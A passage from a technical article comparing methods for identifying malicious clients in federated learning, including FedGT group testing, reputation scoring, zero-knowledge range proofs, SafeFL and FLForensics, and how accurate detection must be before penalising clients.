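With 16 clients in two groups each, the server starts with 32 copies of updates. If client 0 is malicious, the server deletes 8 copies to remove 2 bad ones. If clients 0 and 5 are malicious, the server deletes 16 copies to remove 4 bad ones. Ma and colleagues argue that this doesn't harm the model because the remaining 16 copies match the number of updates in ordinary training. But these copies come from only 12 clients. Four clients (10, 11, 14 and 15) are counted twice, eight are counted once, and the four flagged clients aren't counted at all.

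This unevenness would have been hard to notice in the tests because the clients' data were interchangeable. The 2022 experiments used two image datasets, handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, and Ma and colleagues added CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, in the 2023 journal version.

In the 2022 experiments, every attack the protocol had to detect involved illegal parameter values. Neither the two checks on commitments nor the range check detects mislabelled training data.

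## What happens when group tests are unreliable?

The grid protocol flags a client only if all of its groups fail, so one mistaken pass clears an attacker. If a test misses 10% of contaminated groups, an attacker in three groups escapes 27% of the time. Tests that can detect mislabelled training data, such as measuring a group's accuracy on a validation set, sometimes pass contaminated groups and sometimes fail clean ones.

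FedGT, the method that Xhemrishi and colleagues developed, therefore treats the test results as evidence rather than proof, and uses the results from all the groups to estimate how likely each client is to be malicious. The idea comes from group testing, which finds a few defective items by testing them in pools, as laboratories do with medical samples.

### Five clients and two groups

An assignment matrix records who belongs to which group, with a 1 for each member. Xhemrishi and colleagues give an example with five clients and two groups:

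| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The server writes the test results as a vector, with 1 for a group that failed and 0 for a group that passed. Suppose for now that the tests are perfect. If the result is (0, 0), there are no attackers. If it is (1, 0), clients 2, 3 and 5 are innocent, and the attackers are client 1, client 4 or both. Likewise, (0, 1) means the attackers are client 3, client 5 or both. If both groups fail, 25 sets of attackers are possible. Sixteen of these include client 2, with any combination of the others. The other nine have at least one attacker from clients 1 and 4 and at least one from clients 3 and 5.

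Working back from the results to the clients is called decoding. Suppose each client has a 20% chance of being malicious before the tests, and each test is wrong 5% of the time. The chance that client 2 is malicious and both groups fail is 0.2 × 0.95², or 0.1805. Adding up all 32 possible sets of attackers gives a 0.2924 chance that both groups fail. Client 2 is therefore malicious with probability 0.1805/0.2924, or 62%. The same calculation gives the other entries:

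| Failed groups | Sets that fit if tests are perfect | Client 2 | Clients 1 and 4, each | Clients 3 and 5, each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.2% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Group 1 only | 3 | 4.8% | 49.3% | 2.5% |
| Group 2 only | 3 | 4.8% | 2.5% | 49.3% |
| Both | 25 | 61.7% | 31.8% | 31.8% |

When only group 1 fails, client 2 stays under slight suspicion because group 2 may have passed by mistake.

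With 15 clients, there are 32,768 possible sets of attackers. FedGT avoids listing them by going through the clients one at a time and tracking only which groups would contain an attacker so far. The computation still roughly doubles with each extra group, and Xhemrishi and colleagues say their exact decoder is impractical for thousands of clients.

### Two rules for flagging clients

Both of FedGT's decoding rules start by estimating the number of attackers. The server counts the groups that passed and picks the number of attackers that best explains this count. It considers only numbers small enough that the chance of every group containing an attacker is at most 20%. In the five-client example, this allows only one attacker. A single attacker contaminates both groups only if it is client 2, a 20% chance, whereas two random attackers contaminate both 80% of the time.

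A count rule (FedGT-n̂m in the paper) flags exactly the estimated number of clients, starting with the most suspicious. It flags client 2 if both groups fail. If only group 1 fails, it must flag one client, but clients 1 and 4 are equally suspicious. If there really is one attacker, the choice between them is no better than chance.

The threshold rule (FedGT-Δ) computes how much more likely the test results would be if a client were malicious than if it were benign, and flags the client if this ratio is above a cut-off. When only group 1 fails, the ratio is 3.9 for clients 1 and 4, so a cut-off of 1 would flag both. When both groups fail, the ratio is 6.5 for client 2 and 1.9 for each of the others, so the same cut-off would flag all five, even though each of the other four has a 68% chance of being innocent. Xhemrishi and colleagues acknowledge that their method flags everyone if every group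 fails.

The operator chooses the cut-off in advance, by simulating attackers and minimising

β × (missed attackers / all clients) + (1 − β) × (false alarms / all clients).

The weight β applies only to the threshold rule. At 0.5, missing an attacker is as bad as flagging an innocent client, and at 0.9 it is nine times as bad. An operator who thought flagging an innocent client was ten times worse than missing an attacker would set β to about 0.09. Xhemrishi and colleagues recommend a value below 0.5 when clients' data differ, to avoid penalising correct but unique data, but in their experiments they assumed no prior knowledge and used 0.5 throughout.

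### What the server learns from overlapping groups

Overlapping groups can expose a client even if no group is small. Suppose the server receives the summed updates A + B, A + C and B + C. If it adds the first two sums and subtracts the third, it gets twice A's update. Checking each group, or each pair of groups, would not reveal this problem.

Proposition 1 of Xhemrishi and colleagues therefore covers every way of adding, subtracting and scaling the sums. If every nonzero result still mixes the updates of at least *r* clients, they consider the arrangement as private as secure aggregation over *r* clients. In their main experiments, 15 clients formed eight overlapping groups of four, and *r* was four. In a larger test, 30 clients formed 12 groups of six, and *r* was six.

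The comparison with secure aggregation somewhat overstates the privacy of group testing. In the main experiments, the server learned eight independent sums about the 15 clients, whereas a single secure aggregation over all of them would have revealed only one. Proposition 1 also assumes that malicious clients only poison their data before training, so it does not cover clients who collude with the server.

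A group of four may not hide its members equally well either. *Privacy Leakage in Federated Learning*, a 2026 paper on vehicle networks, shows that when clients are in separate groups of *K*, an attacker at the server can trace an update to the right member with a probability of at most 1/*K*. This limit holds only if the members' updates are statistically indistinguishable. Very small groups or heavily skewed data can make tracing easier. A client with unusual data may therefore get less protection from its group, and it is also more likely to fail an honest test.

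### Five attackers among 15 clients

FedGT can use any group test. In Xhemrishi and colleagues' experiments, the server measured how well each group's model performed on the validation set and summarised part of the model's weights as a single number. It then clustered the groups by these two values, since groups with the same number of attackers tend to have similar values. The groups in the cluster with the best average performance passed, and all other groups failed.

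Because the test is relative, at least one group always passes. If every group contains an attacker, the least damaged groups still pass, which counts in favour of the attackers in them. A preliminary check can put all the groups in one cluster, so they all pass. For the skin images, the researchers set this check's threshold to zero because the clients' data varied so much. This made the server unlikely to conclude that every group was clean.

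When attackers mislabelled one class, the test gave the wrong result for 5.4% of groups on handwritten digits, 9.2% on CIFAR-10 and 19.5% on the skin images. If these mistakes were independent, all eight results would be correct 64%, 46% and 18% of the time.

The table shows the results with five attackers, who labelled horses as deer on CIFAR-10 and melanomas as moles on the skin images. Attack success is the share of horses or melanomas that the final model misclassified in this way. RFA, an earlier defence, computes an approximate geometric median of the updates under secure aggregation and does not identify anyone.

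| | CIFAR-10 attack success | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Skin-image attack success | Skin-image balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 38.4% | 78.1% | 38.7% | 60.3% |
| RFA | 25.2% | 79.7% | 38.5% | 61.7% |
| FedGT, count rule | 18.6% | 79.5% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| FedGT, threshold rule | 5.3% | 76.5% | 17.7% | 54.9% |
| Only the attackers removed | 3.7% | 80.5% | 20.0% | 61.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the threshold rule nearly eliminated the attack, but accuracy was 4.0 percentage points lower than with only the attackers removed and 1.6 points lower than with no defence. The count rule lost only one point of accuracy but let through much more of the attack, and its attack success varied widely between runs (standard deviation 7.9 points). The difficulty was estimating the number of attackers. With three attackers, the count rule held attack success to 4.3%, close to the 3.6% with only the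 attackers removed. With five, more groups were contaminated, and the number that passed gave less information about the number of attackers.

The server tested the groups only once, in the fifth round for these two datasets. That round needed about twice as much communication as an ordinary round of secure aggregation, while RFA needs about three times as much in every round. But a single test can't detect a client that starts poisoning afterwards. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that the server could test in every round, which would take more communication. They consider late attacks unrealistic among established institutions, where they expect poisoned data to be in place before training starts.

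Identifying attackers did not always protect the model better. In another experiment, attackers shifted every label by one to lower the model's overall accuracy. On CIFAR-10, RFA did about as well as both FedGT rules with up to four attackers, and better with five.

### How many clients did it get wrong?

Xhemrishi and colleagues divide both false alarms and missed attackers by the total number of clients. This makes both rates look lower than the conventional ones, especially the rate of missed attackers. Suppose that five of 15 clients are malicious, and a method misses one attacker and flags two benign clients. The paper's rates would be 1/15 (6.7%) for missed attackers and 2/15 (13.3%) for false alarms. The conventional rates are 1/5 and 2/10, both 20%. For this mix of clients, multiplying the paper's missed-attacker rate by 3 and its false-alarm rate by 1.5 gives the conventional rates.

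For the real experiments the paper gives only the average of the two rates, pooled over different numbers of attackers. With 15 clients, multiplying this average by 30 gives the number of clients that the method classified wrongly in a typical run. These are the results for attacks on a single class:

| | Count rule: reported average | Clients wrong | Threshold rule: reported average | Clients wrong |
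|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 8.13% | 2.4 | 10.54% | 3.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.78% | 2.6 | 13.80% | 4.1 |
| Skin images | 8.83% | 2.6 | 19.83% | 5.9 |

A detector that flagged nobody would be wrong about every attacker, an average of 2.5 clients if the pooled runs had zero to five attackers, or 3 if they had one to five. By this measure, the count rule barely improves on flagging nobody, although it greatly reduced the harm to the model. The measure weights every mistake equally and doesn't show that the rule works much better with few attackers than with many.

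The averages also don't show how many of the mistakes were false accusations, so they can't be converted into precision. But if the count rule estimates the number of attackers correctly, it flags one innocent client for every attacker it misses.

Simulations of the threshold rule suggest that random test errors were not the main difficulty. Xhemrishi and colleagues designed the decoder for a 5% test error rate, then varied the true rate from 1% to 20%. The combined error hardly changed. With four attackers, it was 0.14 at the lowest rate and 0.16 at the highest. But a combined error of 0.14 means about 4.2 wrong decisions among 15 clients, slightly more than the four that a detector flagging nobody would make. Even with nearly perfect tests, eight groups of four cannot reliably separate four attackers from eleven benign clients.

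### Honest clients with unusual data

These simulations assume that each group's test goes wrong independently. Overlapping groups can correct independent errors, because a benign client in a group that wrongly fails its test will usually also belong to a group that passes. But an honest client with unusual data can make every group it joins look suspicious, just as it does when the server reshuffles separate groups. An attacker would produce the same pattern, so adding more groups adds false evidence against the honest client.

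In the skin-image experiments, two of the 15 clients had especially lopsided data, which biased their models towards particular labels. Xhemrishi and colleagues explain that FedGT sometimes flagged such clients even though their data wasn't poisoned. With five attackers, the threshold rule excluded so many benign clients that balanced accuracy was 6.1 points lower than when only the attackers were removed.

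In some runs of the label-shifting attack, the decoder mistakenly flagged benign clients with more typical data and left the model to learn from those with unusual data.

Removing an unusual client can reduce the success of an attack. In the same test, the model misclassified fewer melanomas as moles under the threshold rule than when only the attackers were removed. Xhemrishi and colleagues count this as an advantage of their method, and it may be one for an operator who wants to catch melanomas. But it is a poor basis for a penalty, because the test shows that a client's data hurts the model on one measure, not that the client broke the rules. The researchers conclude that mixed data call for a new test, since theirs assumes that benign clients behave alike.

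### Reshuffling the groups and keeping score

FedGT infers which clients are malicious from a single round of overlapping groups. The server can instead use separate groups, reshuffle them every round and accumulate evidence about each client over time. *SMTFL* (Zhao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts clients into groups of three. If a group's update lowers the model's accuracy by more than a set tolerance, each member loses a point. If the update raises accuracy by more than the tolerance, each member gains a point. Smaller changes leave the scores unchanged. The server excludes a client whose total falls too low.

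An honest client loses points when it shares a group with an attacker, but it will probably have different partners in the next round, whereas an attacker submits a bad update in every group it joins. Zhao and colleagues tested this with 150 clients, a quarter of them malicious. With 37 malicious clients, an honest client has at least one malicious partner in 43.6% of rounds. An attacker that loses a point every round reaches minus six after six rounds. The chance that an honest client has had a malicious partner in all six is about 0.7%.

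Their experiments used four image datasets and varied how many points a client could lose before exclusion:

| Exclusion threshold (points lost) | Attackers located | Honest clients excluded |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95–100% | 0.9–10.6% |
| 5 | 100% | 0.9–9.7% |
| 6 | 100% | 0–4.4% |
| 7 | 100% | 0.9–2.7% |
| 8 | 100% | 0–1.0% |
| 9 | 97.3–100% | 0–1.8% |

Zhao and colleagues claim that their method locates over 95% of malicious clients and wrongly flags at most 5% of honest ones. The second figure holds only for thresholds of 6 or more. They chose 6 as the default after comparing results on these same datasets, so performance on new data could be worse. Higher thresholds spare more honest clients but leave attackers in the system for longer. The false positive rate also rose when the clients' data were highly skewed. (Even 5% can mean that many of the clients punished are innocent, if attackers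 are rare.)

The most important condition is that every attacker misbehaves in every round. Suppose each of the 37 attackers attacks at random in a quarter of rounds, and every clean group improves the model enough to earn a point. An attacker's group would then contain a bad update in about 34% of rounds and earn a point in the other 66%, so its score would tend to rise and it would probably never be excluded. Poisoning would be less frequent, but the scores would no longer identify the attackers.

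A flagged client also loses its privacy. To remove its influence from the model, the server recovers the client's past updates with the help of other clients, who hold shares of the decryption keys. If the client was innocent, the server can now read individual updates that grouping was meant to hide.

Before that point, the server and two members of a group can jointly expose the third member's update. Zhao and colleagues argue that honest members would refuse because they would risk exposing their own updates too. But a malicious client that submits made-up updates has no real update to protect. Zhao and colleagues respond that the server can penalise clients that collude, but the server would have to be part of the collusion itself.

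*Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) applies a milder version of shared blame to everyone who took part in a bad round. Clients start with a reputation of 1, and those with higher reputations are more likely to be selected. The server multiplies every participant's reputation by a number below 1 after a bad round and by a number slightly above 1 after a good round, up to the original maximum.

The paper describes the loss to honest clients as momentary, but its length depends on how much a bad round lowers a client's reputation and how much a good round raises it. If a bad round halves the reputation and each good round raises it by 10%, full recovery takes eight good rounds. The method also needs different clients to take part in different rounds. In cross-silo training, where every institution takes part in every round, all the reputations would rise and fall together, so they could not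 be used to identify who was responsible.

### Comparing sums with and without a client

A pass-or-fail test discards information because it treats a group that barely fails the same as one that fails badly. *FedAttr* (Zhang, Guo and Huang, 2026) instead uses overlapping sums to estimate each client's update, then scores the estimate. It addresses a different kind of misconduct, in which several institutions fine-tune a language model together and some of them train on documents whose licence forbids it. The owner of the documents has hidden a statistical watermark in the text and wants to know which institutions used the documents.

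To examine one target client, the server requests sums of updates over random sets of clients, some that include the target and some that do not. The sets with the target have one more member, so both kinds contain the same number of other clients. The server averages the sums of each kind and subtracts the average without the target from the average with it. The other clients' updates cancel on average but not exactly, which leaves the target's update plus some noise. Doubling the number of sums halves the variance of this noise.

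The owner then measures how much the estimated update strengthens the watermark in the current model, because the shared model already carries traces of the watermark from earlier rounds. When Zhang, Guo and Huang applied the detector directly to individual updates, it wrongly flagged more than 57% of innocent clients, even with full access to those updates. Finally, the owner adds the scores from all rounds and divides by the square root of the number of rounds. This keeps random variation about the same size while the gap between guilty and innocent clients grows, doubling when the number of rounds quadruples.

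In experiments, the method identified every client that had used the watermarked documents, and no others, within five rounds. It added 6.3% to the training time. Its identification was much more accurate than FedGT's, but the task is easier because the clients follow the protocol and do not try to hide, and the owner knows exactly which signal to look for. Someone defending against poisoning often has neither advantage.

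The method also shows that privacy with overlapping groups depends on more than the size of the smallest group. Each sum meets the secure aggregation protocol's minimum size, yet together the sums give the server a noisy estimate of one client's update. The estimate would be exact if the sets with and without that client contained the same other clients, so the server must check for this and draw new sets if it occurs. Zhang, Guo and Huang prove a limit on how much the estimate reveals in each round, and this limit shrinks as the sets get larger. The proof makes assumptions about how clients' updates are distributed and applies only to a server that follows the protocol. A server that skipped the check could choose sets that differ only by the target client and compute that client's update exactly.

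## Can a single client be shown to be at fault without group tests?

With group tests, the server infers what one client did from sums that include other clients' updates. It can instead check each client separately, either by asking the client to prove that its hidden update obeys a rule or by giving up secure aggregation and reading every update.

### Proving that a hidden update obeys a rule

A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In the earlier hospital example, hospital C could prove that its number lies between 0 and 5 without revealing that it is 4.

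One of the simplest ways to do this starts with a Pedersen commitment, which is a value

*P* = *gˣhʳ*.

Here *x* is the hospital's number, *r* is a random number that only the hospital knows, and *g* and *h* are public numbers chosen so that nobody knows which power of *h* equals *g*. The hospital can't find a different *x* that gives the same *P*, so it can't change its number later. The server can't work out *x* from *P*, because every possible *x* gives *P* with some *r*. The grid protocol's commitments leaked because they had no random number like *r*.

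The proof then has three steps.

1. The server divides *P* by *g*⁰, *g*¹ and so on up to *g*⁵, which gives six quotients. If *x* is 4, then *P*/*g*⁴ equals *hʳ*, so C knows which power of *h* gives this quotient. It doesn't know this for the other five.
2. C can prove that it knows the exponent *r* of a quotient *Q*. It picks a random *k* and sends *hᵏ*. The server replies with a random challenge *e*, and C answers with *z* = *k* + *er*. The server checks that *hᶻ* equals *hᵏ* × *Qᵉ*. If *r* is 7, *k* is 4 and *e* is 3, the answer is 25, and *h*²⁵ does equal *h*⁴ × (*h*⁷)³. The random *k* keeps *r* secret.
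3. Doing this for one quotient would reveal *x*, so C gives an answer for all six. A client that knows a challenge in advance can fake the answer by choosing *z* first and working backwards to the opening message. C therefore picks five of the challenges itself and fakes those answers. After C has sent its opening messages, the server announces a random total, and the six challenges must add up to it. This fixes the sixth challenge, which C has to answer honestly. The server sees six valid answers and can't tell which one is genuine.

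If C's number is 6, C doesn't know the exponent of any of the quotients. It would have to fake all six answers, and its challenges would have to add up to a total it could not predict. A 6 went unnoticed in the original example, but here the server catches it and knows that it came from C.

C must also show that the number in its proof is the one it added to the sum. *Privacy-Preserving Data Aggregation with Public Verifiability Against Internal Adversaries* (Palazzo, Dekker and colleagues, 2024) uses a proof that two Pedersen commitments contain the same value. The same technique could repair the grid protocol by letting a client show that its row and column copies match without revealing its update.

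Proofs this simple are large. For each parameter with three permitted values, the client sends a 33-byte commitment, three 32-byte challenges and three 32-byte answers, a total of 225 bytes. For the digit classifier with 24,330 parameters, that comes to about 5.5 megabytes per round, roughly 350 times the size of the plain quantized update. More compact proofs exist, such as the Bulletproofs that Palazzo and colleagues suggest for checking ranges.

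*EIFFeL* (2021) presents a complete system for checking hidden updates. The operator can choose any rule, and the system excludes from the sum any update that breaks it, without revealing the update, which the grid protocol can't do. With 100 clients and 10% poisoning, *EIFFeL* reports training a handwritten-digit classifier to the same accuracy as without an attack, at 2.4 seconds per round. Digit classifiers are small, so this is a poor guide to how long a round would take with a large language model.

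A failed proof shows that the client broke the rule, though the cause could be faulty software. It is still much better evidence than a failed group test, because a client can check its own update before sending it. If the rule is a size limit, no client with working software needs to fail, because an honest client with unusual data can shrink its update to fit, though this reduces its influence on the model. A failed proof loses this advantage if the rule compares each client's update with the others, because the client can't know in advance whether it will pass.

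A passed proof does not show that the client's data were harmless. In *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2024) had 20 of 100 clients train on CIFAR-10 photographs that contained a small pattern, or trigger, and carried a false label. These clients did not enlarge their updates, yet the finished model gave the false label to 68.2% of images with the trigger. A second attack, in which the clients calculate their updates to avoid standing out, reached 95.6%. The experiments did not limit the size of updates, but a limit loose enough for honest clients would probably have let most of these updates through.

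### Testing every model on artificial data

If the server can read individual updates, it can look for harmful behaviour as well as broken rules. *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning* (Dou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes SafeFL, which tests every client's model on artificial data.

For the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server sorts the clients' models into clusters, averages only the largest cluster, and saves the resulting shared models. It then creates 100 artificial examples and adjusts them until training one saved model on them for 15 steps produces a model close to the shared model from 15 rounds later. The examples only have to give malicious models a higher loss, a measure of error, than benign ones, so they don't have to resemble the clients' data.

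In each later round, the server calculates every client's loss on these examples. One variant, SafeFL-CL, clusters the losses and flags every client outside the largest cluster. The other, SafeFL-ML, flags every client whose loss is above the median.

Dou and colleagues tested SafeFL on five image datasets against six main attacks, with 30% of clients malicious. The clustering variant correctly classified 94% to 100% of clients. Its reported false positive rates were 0% to 10%, and it missed 0% to 9% of attackers.

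The results may list these two error rates in the wrong columns. One of the older detectors in the comparison has a listed false positive rate of 100%, no missed attackers and an accuracy of 70%. Since 30% of the clients were attackers, a detector that flagged every client would be 30% accurate, and one that flagged nobody would be 70% accurate. Most of the other accuracies also match the error rates only if the columns are swapped. Swapping them hardly changes the overall range for SafeFL-CL, but it does change individual results. Under an adaptive attack on CIFAR-10, precision is about 93% with the columns as labelled and 87% with them swapped.

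The median variant has a more serious problem. As Dou and colleagues acknowledge, it must flag about half of all clients in every round. When there are no attackers, all of those flags are wrong, so its accuracy can only be about 50%. The reported accuracy in that case is between 92% and 99%, which cannot be the accuracy of the rule as written.

These rates are per-round averages. The server ignores a flagged client's model for that round and lets the client return in the next, because permanent exclusion could remove benign clients. An operator who wanted to penalize a client would need to decide how many flags are enough. Training on CIFAR-10 took 1,500 rounds, so an honest client with a 1% chance of a false flag per round would collect about 15 flags. A client that attacked in every round might collect well over 1,000. A high threshold could separate the two if all honest clients were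 equally likely to be falsely flagged, but a client with unusual data might be flagged much more often.

SafeFL requires the server to see every client's model, so it gives up the protection of secure aggregation entirely. Dou and colleagues suggest that clients could add random noise to their models before sending them, but one noise level they tested reduced the accuracy of ordinary averaging from 85% to 70%.

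### Tracing an attack after it has worked

FLForensics, the method that Jia and colleagues developed, begins after someone has found an input that makes the deployed model give the attacker's chosen label. By default, the server saves the shared model and every client's update in every tenth round of training. It uses these records to estimate how far each client pushed the model towards the wrong answer. Client *i*'s score is

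*sᵢ* = −Σₜ *αₜ* ∇ℓ(*x*, *y*; *wₜ*) · *gₜ*⁽ⁱ⁾.

Here *x* is the misclassified input, *y* is the wrong label, *wₜ* is the shared model in saved round *t*, *gₜ*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the client's update, and *αₜ* is the learning rate. The loss ℓ is low when the model confidently gives *x* the label *y*, and the gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that raises the loss fastest. A client whose updates point the opposite way therefore gets a high score.

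Some honest clients also get high scores. If the attacker's label is "bird", an honest client with many photographs of birds will push the model towards answering "bird". The server therefore calculates a second score, *s′ᵢ*, using an image of random noise labelled "bird". The honest client scores highly on both images, while an attacker scores highly only on the image with the trigger.

The server clusters the clients by their two scores and ignores clusters whose average first score is not positive. It then compares the ratio *s′*/*s* in each remaining cluster with the ratio for all of them together. Suppose the average scores are:

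| Clients | Number | *s* | *s′* | *s′*/*s* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 20 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Honest, with many birds | 10 | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Other honest clients | 70 | −1 | −1 | Ignored |

The cut-off is (20 × 1 + 10 × 6) / (20 × 10 + 10 × 6), or about 0.31. The attackers' ratio is below it, so the server flags them and clears the clients with many birds.

Jia and colleagues tested the method on four image datasets and one dataset of tweets, with three attacks on each and 20% of clients malicious. It flagged no benign clients in 12 of the 15 combinations. In the other three, it flagged one to three benign clients, and the lowest precision was about 87%. It caught every attacker in 13 combinations and missed 10% and 12.5% of them in the other two. Without the second score, the method flagged 10 of the 80 benign clients in the main CIFAR-10 test, which lowered precision from 100% to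 67%.

Detection rates can depend heavily on the details of an attack. Both papers test an older method, FLDetector, against a backdoor attack on CIFAR-10. FLDetector classified every client correctly in Dou and colleagues' version of the attack, but only 40% of clients in Jia and colleagues' version, in which the attackers did not enlarge their updates.

A further problem for penalties is that FLForensics always accuses someone if any cluster has a positive average score. Its cut-off is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one cluster must be at or below it. When Jia and colleagues tried a 2 × 2 pixel trigger, which was too small for the attack to work, the method flagged 10 of the 80 benign clients and none of the 20 attackers.

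An investigation therefore has to start from an attack, not an ordinary mistake by the model. Jia and colleagues propose a preliminary check that treats the input as an ordinary mistake if the two scores are similar in every suspicious cluster. It correctly classified 48 of 50 attack inputs and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes. But ordinary mistakes may be far more common. If users report 1,000 of them along with 10 attack inputs, the check will let through about 20 ordinary mistakes and 10 attack inputs, so about two-thirds of the investigations would start from an error no attacker caused.

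The method does not work for attacks that lower the model's overall accuracy, because these attacks have no special input to trace. It also misses some clients that attack only occasionally, though attacking less often weakens the attack. When malicious clients attacked in a random 20% of rounds, the method missed 35% of them, but the trigger worked only 20% of the time.

Saving the updates prolongs the loss of privacy. For CIFAR-10, the server kept 15.22 gigabytes of records covering 150 rounds and 100 clients. In the keyboard example, these records would reveal words each person had typed. Jia and colleagues argue that storage adds no risk while the server is secure, but concede that someone who broke in after training could take the records.

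In principle, the server could store commitments instead. A client's score is a weighted sum of the numbers in its updates, and the server can combine Pedersen commitments to those numbers into a commitment to the score. After an attack, each client would reveal only its score and prove that it matches the commitment. The experiments scaled every update to the same length, so the client would also have to prove the original length. But the clients would have to remain available after training, and an attacker would have little reason to cooperate.

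### Evidence that other people can check

Even an accurate method may convince only the server. A client that loses a deposit might appeal to a court, an auditor or the other clients, who would need evidence they can check themselves.

Some cryptographic protocols offer identifiable abort, which means that the protocol either finishes correctly or identifies at least one cheater to all the honest participants. The participants can then agree on whom to exclude, but they may be unable to prove the cheating to an outsider.

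Public verifiability means anyone can check a claim using public information. The claim might be that the server added the updates correctly, which is different from a claim about who tried to disrupt the process.

Küsters, Truderung and Vogt formally defined accountability in 2010. Under their definition, a judge must not blame anyone who followed the protocol, and must blame someone if the protocol fails to achieve its goal. The verdict can be that either A or B cheated, but individual accountability requires the judge to name a particular party that broke the rules.

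This is close to the difference between coarse-grained and fine-grained identification, but the standard is stricter, and a detector that regularly flags 3% of honest clients does not meet it. Poisoned data are also a problem, because a client can train on mislabelled images and still follow every step of the protocol correctly. Unless the protocol includes a checkable rule about the data, the judge has no violation to find.

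Palazzo and colleagues' protocol makes the total publicly verifiable, but not the accusation. In their setting, smart meters report electricity use to an aggregator, which plays the role of the server and may lie about the total and collude with some of the users. The users help one another sign their readings, and the aggregator combines the signatures into one that matches only the true total. Anyone with the verification key can check it.

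A malicious user could spoil the combined signature, so an extension called mPVAS-IV tries to find the culprit. If a user receives a faulty signature, it complains to the aggregator, which checks what each helper contributed. The aggregator expels any helper whose contribution was wrong, or the user who complained if all the contributions were correct. If the combined signature still fails, the aggregator asks each user to prove that its signature contains its registered key and its committed reading, and expels those who can't. The protocol then restarts without them.

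The aggregator makes these decisions alone. Some of the checks use values that a trusted party gave only to the aggregator during setup, and users can communicate only through it. It could falsely claim that a contribution was wrong or that a proof never arrived, and the expelled user would have little evidence to the contrary. Palazzo and colleagues assume that the aggregator will not disrupt the service in this way. That assumption is reasonable if the aggregator is a company that loses money when it expels customers, but less reasonable if it keeps the deposits of customers it expels.

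Publishing everything needed to check individual signatures would be unsafe. Palazzo and colleagues point out that anyone who could verify a single user's signature could also discover that user's reading by trying every possible value. Public evidence about one client must therefore hide the value, for example with zero-knowledge proofs.

If clients digitally sign their messages, the server can't invent a message in a client's name. But the proof about hospital C's number still wouldn't convince an outsider, because the server chose the random total for the challenges and could lie about it afterwards to make a valid proof look invalid. The usual solution is to calculate the total from a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the client's opening messages. Neither side can then choose it freely, and anyone can repeat the check. Palazzo and colleagues note that their equality proof can work this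 way.

Missing messages are harder to judge because a signature can't show whether a client failed to send a proof or the server threw it away. Clients could post their proofs to a public ledger, which would at least show what they had submitted and when.

With signed messages, the methods would give an outsider the following evidence:

| Method | What the outsider would need | What it would show |
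|---|---|---|
| Proof of a size limit | The client's commitment and failed proof | The client's message broke the rule |
| Grid of groups | All members' masked messages and commitments | Every group containing the client failed |
| FedGT or SMTFL | The group sums, test data and settings | The client was probably malicious, if the method's assumptions hold |
| SafeFL | All clients' models for the round and the artificial examples | The client's loss was unusual |
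| FLForensics | All saved updates, the shared models and the two inputs | The client pushed the model towards the wrong label |

The size limit is the only case in which the outsider needs information from the accused client alone. SafeFL and FLForensics compare clients with one another, so an appeal by one client could expose every client's updates.

### When the server gains from an accusation

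Jia and colleagues assume that no attacker controls the server, and Dou and colleagues treat the server as the defender. These assumptions are natural if the operator only wants a good model, because falsely accusing a client means losing useful data. They are harder to defend if the operator profits from penalties.

Suppose 100 clients each leave a deposit of $1,000, and the operator keeps the deposits of those it flags. Twenty clients are malicious, and the detector, used honestly, flags all of them along with three of the 80 benign clients. The operator receives $23,000, of which $3,000 comes from innocent clients, so it would lose money by making the detector more accurate. It could also flag a fourth innocent client to gain another $1,000. An outsider who knew that the detector usually flagged about 4% of benign clients would have no reason to suspect that the operator had flagged the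 fourth deliberately.

The server can influence the result without falsifying any records. In FLForensics, it can choose the misclassified input, the random image and the rounds to save, so it could try many random images and report only the calculation that flagged a client it wanted to remove. Someone else could also supply an input designed to mislead, a problem Jia and colleagues leave to future work. The operator could reduce these risks by fixing its settings and a method for generating the random image before training, and by letting the accused client or an auditor repeat the calculation.

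A dishonest server could also make an honest client look malicious by sending it a different starting model from the one the other clients receive. The client would train correctly, but its update could look abnormal next to the others or push the shared model in a harmful direction. The client's signature on the update would then support the server's false accusation. To protect itself, the client would need the server's signature on the model it received, and its own signature would have to cover both that model and the update.

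Even a complete set of signatures cannot show who controlled a client. If an intruder takes over a hospital's computer and uses its signing key, an auditor will correctly trace the harmful update to the hospital's system but will not know whether anyone at the hospital intended to send it.

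## Why should a penalty fall on the exact attacker?

Identifying a single client takes more communication or computation, or exposes more private information, than identifying its group. Ma and colleagues justify exact identification by appealing to incentives. If the server identifies exactly which clients attacked, the operator can penalise them alone, whereas a penalty on the whole group also punishes its benign members. They also say that clients with high-quality data are reluctant to join without adequate compensation, because taking part uses their computers and bandwidth and may expose private information. They would reward normal clients and punish the malicious ones identified using the grid.

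The argument is plausible, but Ma and colleagues only assert it. They don't model how clients would respond to a penalty, and none of their experiments imposes one. They also don't specify how accurate the identification has to be, which matters for a protocol that can flag two innocent clients along with two attackers.

### A fine that makes attacking unprofitable

A simple model, which does not come from their paper, makes the argument easier to assess. Suppose a client gains *g* by attacking, perhaps because a worse model would hurt a competitor. The operator imposes a fine *F* on every client it flags. It flags a client that attacks with probability *q* and a client that stays honest with probability *φ*. Attacking is then worth *g* − *qF* on average, while staying honest costs *φF*. A client that cares only about its average payoff will refrain if

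(*q* − *φ*)*F* ≥ *g*.

The smallest fine that deters an attack is therefore *g*/(*q* − *φ*). At that fine, an honest client expects to lose *φg*/(*q* − *φ*) through false accusations. It will stay only if the benefits of taking part, minus its other costs, are at least that large.

The first two rows below use the earlier example of 100 clients, five attackers and a perfect group test. The third row is for a detector that identifies individuals but wrongly flags 5% of honest clients and misses 5% of attackers.

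| Who pays the fine | *q* | *φ* | Smallest deterrent fine | Honest client's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in a failed group of ten | 1 | 0.386 | 1.63*g* | 0.63*g* |
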